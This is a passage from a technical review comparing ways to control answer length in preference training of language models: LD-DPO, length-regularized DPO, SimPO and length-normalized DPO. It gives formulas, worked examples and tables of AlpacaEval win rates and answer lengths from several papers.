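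in absolute size. When the preferred answer is longer, its probability is usually lower, so its gradient is larger and training mainly makes the long answer more likely. When the rejected answer is longer, training mainly makes that answer less likely, which need not make the short one more likely. On this account, DPO learns to write at length from some pairs without learning brevity from the others.

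The argument is weak because the ratio above appears only when Liu and colleagues differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities themselves. Training adjusts the model's parameters, and in that calculation the loss gives the log-probabilities of both answers gradients of equal size. Length can still matter in a simpler way, since a longer answer has more tokens and each contributes to the update.

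LD-DPO is useful whether or not the explanation behind it is right. It counts the tokens of both answers in full up to the length of the shorter one, then multiplies the log-probability of each extra token in the longer one by a weight between 0 and 1. If the answers have 100 and 150 tokens and the weight is 0.5, the last 50 tokens of the longer answer count half. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and a weight of 0 ignores the extra tokens.

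Liu and colleagues tested this on six models with preference pairs from UltraFeedback. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, followed by average answer length in tokens.

| | SFT or starting model | DPO | Length-regularized DPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B base | 6.6%, 220 | 6.7%, 266 | 7.6%, 198 | 10.4%, 208 |
| Llama2-13B chat | 23.5%, 452 | 25.5%, 487 | 26.3%, 461 | 28.2%, 449 |
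| Llama3-8B base | 8.4%, 167 | 12.6%, 235 | 12.2%, 155 | 16.8%, 144 |
| Llama3-8B instruct | 38.3%, 326 | 40.2%, 393 | 41.1%, 318 | 44.0%, 308 |
| Qwen2-7B base | 7.6%, 173 | 10.2%, 204 | 8.8%, 168 | 12.1%, 155 |
| Qwen2-7B instruct | 34.1%, 373 | 35.6%, 437 | 38.9%, 365 | 40.9%, 356 |

LD-DPO had the highest win rate on all six models, and Liu and colleagues report that its answers were 10–40% shorter than DPO's. Length-regularized DPO also shortened answers on all six, but it had a higher win rate than DPO on only four and a lower MT-Bench score on five. The comparison somewhat favors LD-DPO, because Liu and colleagues tried ten values of its weight but list only one α, 0.05, for length-regularized DPO.

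The best weight was 0.3 for Llama2 chat, 0.5 for Llama3 instruct and 0.6 for Qwen2 instruct. On Llama3, lowering the weight below 0.5 shortened answers only a little more and made them worse, so the extra tokens evidently carry some information about quality. These results don't show which explanation is correct, since giving less weight to the end of long answers could help under either.

### A bias already in the training data

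A third possibility is that DPO learns to favor length simply because the preferred answers in the training data tend to be longer. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analyze a simplified policy that scores answers by a weighted sum of features. Some features determine quality, while others are spurious, meaning irrelevant to quality but possibly correlated with the labels. They assume that differences in reward are small and solve for the weights DPO would learn from unlimited data.

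Take one quality feature and treat length as the spurious one, with both scaled so that the mean squared difference within a pair is 1. Let q and l be the preferred answer's average advantage in quality and in length, and let c be the average product of the two differences. Their solution then reduces to

length weight = (2 / β) × ( l − c × q ) / ( 1 − c² ).

The weight is generally nonzero if preferred answers are longer on average (l is not zero), which Moya and colleagues call mean bias. It is also generally nonzero if longer answers tend to be better or worse (c is not zero), which they call correlation leakage. More data of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to zero.

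The formula gives a reason to be careful with length balancing, which makes l zero but leaves c in place. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) makes the same point about correcting mean bias in general. If longer answers tend to be better, balancing makes the length weight negative, and the policy gains by writing less at the same quality. This might partly explain why the policy Bu and colleagues trained with a balanced reward model wrote so much less than the SFT model.

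In this simplified model, Park and colleagues' length term subtracts α/β from the length weight and leaves the other weights unchanged. The right α would therefore cancel the length weight, whichever mechanism produced it, but too large an α would make the policy favor short responses.

The analysis shows that DPO can learn a length bias without either of the effects proposed earlier, but it doesn't rule them out. The language-model experiment by Moya and colleagues tested choices between hotels rather than length. A hotel's value depended on price, distance and rating, while features such as lobby size were correlated with value but didn't determine it. DPO's accuracy was 92% on similar data and 64% when those correlations were reversed.

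Their remedy, tie training, adds pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in the spurious features, and labels the winner at random. This raised accuracy under reversed correlations to 87% with no loss on the original kind of data. For length, it would require pairs of equally good answers of different lengths, and producing these at scale remains an unsolved problem. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of ties needed by choosing those where the trained policy's implicit rewards for the two answers differ most. In a test with irrelevant emojis, 500 ties chosen this way gave 68.4% accuracy under reversed correlations, compared with 59.3% for 500 random ties.

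### Choosing alpha

The length term is easy to add to other versions of DPO. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes a method that combines a length penalty with repeated rounds of DPO on new preferences from a reward model. But α still has to be tuned, and the term corrects only for length. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) found that correcting a single attribute this way can leave a bias toward another attribute or replace one bias with another. Their method estimates the annotators' bias toward a chosen attribute during training instead of fixing α in advance. On MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 human annotators, it removed about half of the length increase from DPO without reducing judged quality.

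They also prove that preference labels alone cannot determine the right correction. If all annotators favor longer answers equally, the labels look the same whether long answers are better or the annotators share a bias. Someone has to decide how much of the preference for length to keep. Tuning α against an AI judge makes that decision depend partly on the judge's scores, which may have their own length bias.

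A single α probably won't suit every prompt. At α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the length term reduces the ideal policy's odds of adding 50 tokens by a factor of about 150, whether those tokens complete a proof or repeat its conclusion. Apart from the small test on Phi-2, Park and colleagues used only dialogue and short summaries, so their experiments provide little evidence about tasks that need long answers.

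## SimPO and length-normalized DPO: scoring the average token

Length-regularized DPO charges the same price for every token, and someone has to choose the price. Length normalization avoids that choice by scoring an answer on its average token instead of the sum over all its tokens. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, built a new loss on this idea. Its implicit reward is

r(x, y) = (β / length) × log( policy probability of y ).

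SimPO's reward is β times the response's average log-probability per token. Unlike DPO's reward, it doesn't use a reference model. In one test, removing the reference model cut training time by about 20% and memory use by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation.

The loss on each pair is

−log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) − γ ),

where γ is a target margin that the preferred answer's lead should exceed. Suppose β is 2, γ is 1, and the tokens of the preferred and rejected answers have average log-probabilities of −0.45 and −0.50. The preferred answer leads by 0.1, which is 0.9 short of the margin. The pair's weight in the gradient is then 0.71, compared with 0.48 if γ were zero. In experiments, raising γ made the reward agree with more of the held-out preferences, but the quality of the policy's answers first rose and then fell.

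Meng and colleagues chose this reward because a model generates text from its own probabilities, while DPO trains the ratio of those probabilities to a reference model's. In almost half of the training pairs that a DPO policy's implicit reward ranked correctly, the preferred answer had a lower average log-probability than the rejected one. The argument for this reward is a little loose, since a model normally samples one token at a time and doesn't compare the averages of whole answers.

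### What goes wrong with a sum

Suppose the preferred answer has 200 tokens with a log-probability of −0.45 each, for a total of −90, and the rejected answer has 100 tokens at −0.50 each, for a total of −50. The preferred answer has the higher average, but its sum is 40 lower. If the reward were the sum, training would have to raise the preferred answer's log-probability by 40 relative to the rejected answer's to make the two rewards equal. Doing this through the preferred answer alone would take an increase of 0.2 per token, which is a large change for a pair already ranked correctly by average.

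If the short answer had won instead, its sum would already be 40 higher, leaving training almost nothing to correct. With β at 0.1 and no margin, the pair's gradient weight is 0.98 if the long answer won and 0.02 if the short one did. The policy therefore learns mostly from pairs where the long answer won.

Meng and colleagues tested length normalization by removing it from SimPO. On Mistral-Base, a 7B model, the length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, below DPO's 15.1%, and the policy produced long, repetitive text. On Mistral-Instruct it fell from 32.1% to 19.1%. Setting γ to zero lowered the win rates less, to 16.8% and 30.9%.

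The SimPO paper reports the rank correlation between an answer's average log-probability and its length on held-out data. It was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO, which is close to the SFT model's.

These results show that a loss without a reference model needs normalization, but they are weaker evidence that DPO does. DPO also sums log-probabilities over tokens, but it subtracts the reference model's sum. In the example, the reference model also gives the answers −90 and −50, so both log-ratios start at zero and the long answer has no deficit to make up. The correlation of 0.59 suggests that the subtraction does not fully cancel the effect of length after training.

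The correlation also poorly predicts how long a policy's answers are. On Mistral-Base, DPO had a higher correlation than SimPO but produced shorter answers. On Mistral-Instruct, removing the length normalization shortened answers on AlpacaEval from 2,193 to 2,067 characters but lengthened them on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder, mostly technical prompts.

### Higher scores and longer answers

The main experiments cover four settings. In the Base settings, training starts from SFT models and uses the answers in UltraFeedback. In the Instruct settings, training starts from finished chat models. Each chat model generates five answers to every prompt, and the answers that a reward model scores highest and lowest form the preference pair. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, followed by average answer length in characters.

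| | Starting model | DPO | Length-regularized DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base 7B | 8.4%, 914 | 15.1%, 1,477 | 17.4%, 1,335 | 21.5%, 1,868 |
| Mistral-Instruct 7B | 17.1%, 1,676 | 26.8%, 1,808 | 27.3%, 1,784 | 32.1%, 2,193 |
| Llama-3-Base 8B | 6.2%, 1,082 | 18.2%, 1,585 | 17.6%, 1,529 | 22.0%, 1,795 |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B | 26.0%, 1,920 | 40.3%, 1,883 | 41.1%, 1,854 | 44.7%, 1,825 |

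SimPO had the highest win rate in every setting, ahead of these methods and six others. Length-regularized DPO beat ordinary DPO by 2.3 points on Mistral-Base and by less than one point in both Instruct settings, but did slightly worse on Llama-3-Base.

Meng and colleagues also claim that SimPO involves minimal length exploitation, but their evidence for this is weaker. SimPO's answers were 13–26% longer than DPO's in three of the four settings. Meng and colleagues put the increase on Arena-Hard at only around 5%, but their figures range from 5% shorter to 25% longer.

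The SimPO paper says that SimPO's length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw win rate, and treats this as a stronger sign that the method doesn't exploit length. But on Mistral-Instruct the controlled rate is lower, at 32.1% against a raw rate of 34.8%. DPO's controlled rate is higher than its raw rate in all four settings, so the test doesn't distinguish the two methods. Length control tends to raise the win rate of any model that writes shorter responses than GPT-4 Turbo.

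The Llama-3-Instruct setting gives better evidence, because SimPO led DPO by 4.4 points even though their answers were within about 3% of each other in length. Meng and colleagues later repeated this setting, using a stronger reward model to choose the pairs. SimPO and DPO then both had a raw win rate of 47.5%, but SimPO's answers were 11% shorter, which gave it a higher length-controlled win rate (53.7% against 48.2%).

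Answers from the best SimPO model, however, grew longer. Training Gemma-2-9B with SimPO raised its length-controlled win rate from 51.1% to 72.4%, while its average answer grew from 1,571 to 1,833 characters. The model also rose from 36th to 25th place in public voting on Chatbot Arena, ranking first among models under 10 billion parameters in September 2024. Voters may have found some of the extra length useful, but we can't tell how much from the ranking alone.

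Length normalization removes a distortion in the loss, but it doesn't remove any preference for length in the labels. If the preferred answers are mostly long, raising their average log-probability still makes the policy more likely to start another paragraph where a shorter answer would end. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that preferred answers in UltraFeedback average 269 tokens and rejected ones 235. In the pairs that Llama-3-Instruct wrote, preferred answers average 357 tokens and rejected ones 366. SimPO lengthened Llama-3-Base's answers by two thirds and slightly shortened Llama-3-Instruct's, and DPO changed them in the same directions.

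Mistral-Instruct doesn't fit this pattern. SimPO made its answers 31% longer and DPO made them only 8% longer, although the preferred and rejected answers in its data had comparable lengths. A length imbalance in the labels therefore can't explain the difference.

Comparisons from 2026 only partly support SimPO's lead. Huang and colleagues evaluated the methods on Llama 3 with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and SimPO again beat DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval, by 9.4 points in the Base setting and 7.8 in the Instruct setting. But SimPO's MT-Bench score in the Instruct setting, 6.51, was the lowest of all the methods and below the untrained model's 6.78.

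Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. With a reward model as the judge, SimPO beat DPO in 61% and 59% of comparisons on two sets of prompts, and its answers were 1–3% shorter. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, SimPO scored slightly lower than DPO (15.3% against 16.4%). They did not fully retune the older methods, which matters because SimPO is sensitive to its settings.

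### Training without a reference model

SimPO has no KL penalty. Meng and colleagues found that a small learning rate and varied training data kept the policy reasonably close to the SFT model anyway. But they warned that a policy could in principle reach a low loss while its answers got worse.

SimPO lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, in all four settings. The largest drop was on Llama-3-Instruct, from 68.7% to 50.7%. SimPO's lack of a reference-model penalty can't be the whole reason, since DPO has a reference model and fell to 49.8% in the same setting. SimPO scored 5 points lower than DPO on Mistral-Instruct and 7 points lower on Llama-3-Base, but slightly higher in the other two settings.

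Meng and colleagues suggest that the loss contributes because it depends only on the gap between the two answers. Training can therefore lower the loss while making both answers less likely, as long as the likelihood of the rejected one falls further. This is especially a problem in math, where the answers in a pair may differ by a single digit. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred answers raised GSM8K accuracy from 55.7% to 64.1% in the repeated Llama-3-Instruct setting, but cut the length-controlled win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%.

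The learning rate also had a large effect. In a zero-shot version of the test, with no worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3-Instruct scored 78.5% before training and 57.4% after SimPO with a learning rate of 1e-6. Halving the rate kept accuracy at 77.0% but lowered the AlpacaEval win rate by 9 points. Gemma-2-9B lost no math accuracy at any of the three rates tested.

Preference training doesn't always hurt math. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model on each of five datasets, and GSM8K accuracy rose in all ten runs. One dataset was UltraFeedback, which supplied the prompts for all of Meng and colleagues' main experiments, so those prompts alone are unlikely to have caused the math losses.

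A theoretical account of SimPO helps explain when the missing penalty matters. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, replace the KL penalty of classical RLHF with a bonus of α times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over possible answers. The same steps that lead to DPO's implicit reward then give

r(x, y) = α × log( policy probability of y ) + a term that depends only on x.

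The derivation produces this sum, which is SimPO's reward before it is divided by length. Çağatan and Akgün describe both the length normalization and the margin as practical additions.

They then used the entropy bonus in reinforcement learning with a reward model, training Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts. Training often became unstable, and the policies exploited the reward model. At 2.8B parameters, no setting beat the SFT model, even with very small learning rates. Training with a KL penalty stayed stable at a learning rate at least ten times as high. In the stable runs at 1B, setting the bonus to zero worked about as well as using it. These were single runs, so the differences between model sizes may be due to chance.

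Çağatan and Akgün nevertheless consider SimPO reliable on a fixed dataset. They suspect that the dataset and the margin partly substitute for a reference model, a safeguard that reinforcement learning on newly sampled answers lacks.

### Length-normalized DPO

Length-normalized DPO keeps the reference model and divides DPO's log-ratio by the number of tokens:

r(x, y) = (β / length) × log( policy probability of y / reference probability of y ).

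Ordinary DPO sums the log-ratio over tokens, so a longer answer can score higher even when the average per token is the same. Dividing by length removes this effect and stops the longer answer from dominating the update, a problem LD-DPO also addresses.

Dividing by length makes the log-ratio much smaller, so β has to be larger. Khorasani and colleagues match the two scales by setting

normalized β = average length × ordinary β.

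A normalized β of 5 corresponds to an ordinary β of 0.1 for answers of 50 tokens, 0.05 for answers of 100 tokens, and only 0.001 for answers of 5,000 tokens. A β of 5 therefore doesn't mean that training holds the policy 50 or 100 times closer to the reference model. For very long answers, it holds the policy less closely than an ordinary β of 0.05 or 0.1 would.

Normalization has a side effect that follows from the formula, though it is an inference rather than an experimental result. Solving for the ideal policy gives

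policy probability = reference probability × exp( length × (r − c) / β ),

where c is a constant for each prompt. Take two equally good answers whose reward exceeds c by 0.1, with β at 5. The policy multiplies the probability of a 100-token answer by 7.4 and that of a 200-token answer by 55. Ordinary DPO would multiply both by the same factor. So in theory the normalized loss favors the longer of two equally good answers when both are better than c, and suppresses the longer one more when both are worse.

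Developers use length-normalized DPO in current models. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-billion-parameter mathematics model that went through a short stage of it with β = 5. The preference pairs came from the Olmo 3 project, where a 32B model wrote the preferred answers and a 0.6B model wrote the rejected ones. Prignano and colleagues chose normalization so that differences in length would not affect the preference signal.

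The model's test scores suggest that its answers got longer anyway. With a limit of about 128,000 tokens per answer, this stage raised accuracy on all seven math benchmarks, for example from 59.4% to 66.0% on BeyondAIME. With a limit of about 64,000 tokens, accuracy fell on four of the seven, including BeyondAIME, where it went from 57.2% to 52.3%. The most likely explanation is that the model reasoned for longer and hit the lower limit more often. Since accuracy rose under the higher limit, the added length was not length exploitation. But Prignano and colleagues did not compare the result with ordinary DPO, so it doesn't show what normalization contributed.

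Some researchers now treat normalization as the default. In *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, Wu and Echarghaoui (2025) use "DPO" to mean the normalized version unless they say otherwise. They justify this by citing *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian et al., 2024), though its comparison supports a narrower conclusion. Length-normalized DPO and SimPO did better than DPO on average across all the settings tested, but at their best settings the three methods scored about the same, and SimPO won only 51% of direct comparisons with either of the others. Normalization may therefore be most useful to developers who can't run a long search for good settings. SimPO also moved further from the SFT model than length-normalized DPO did.

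### Mixed results

Meng and colleagues tested length normalization in DPO. It raised the length-controlled win rate on Mistral-Base from 15.1% to 21.0%, almost as high as SimPO's, but lowered it on Mistral-Instruct from 26.8% to 21.7%. They note that the preferred answers were noticeably longer than the rejected ones in the Mistral-Base data, but similar in length in the Mistral-Instruct data. This suggests that normalization helps mainly when the data has a length bias.

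Khorasani and colleagues found at most a small gain from length normalization on HelpSteer3. They trained a version of DPO whose margin depends on how strongly the annotators preferred the winning answer. With normalization, its win rate against ordinary DPO rose from 58.1% to 62.0% on one set of prompts and from 54.8% to 56.6% on the other. These differences are small relative to the confidence intervals.

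The clearest negative result comes from Huang and colleagues, whose method gives each token a different weight in the DPO loss. They ask the starting model to judge which of two answers is better, then weight each token by how much attention the model pays to it when giving its verdict. The weights average 1 within each answer, so the loss still grows with length as in ordinary DPO. They also tested a normalized version on Llama-3-Instruct:

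| | Without normalization | With normalization |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 60.8% | 62.0% |
| AlpacaEval, raw | 58.3% | 55.7% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.19 | 6.79 |
| Arena-Hard | 52.1% | 44.6% |

A badly chosen β is unlikely to be the cause. They raised it from 0.005 to 2.0, close to the 1.8 needed to offset dividing by the average answer length of about 360 tokens. They suggest that the normalized loss trains the model to maximize average reward per token, which can lower the total reward of an answer.

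Some of the drop may come from the judge's preference for longer answers. The raw AlpacaEval win rate fell while the length-controlled rate rose, which would happen if normalization shortened the answers. The Arena-Hard and MT-Bench scores were not corrected for length, so shorter answers could have lost points there without being worse. But the preferred answers in this data were already slightly shorter than the rejected ones, so there was no bias toward long answers for normalization to correct, as on Mistral-Instruct.
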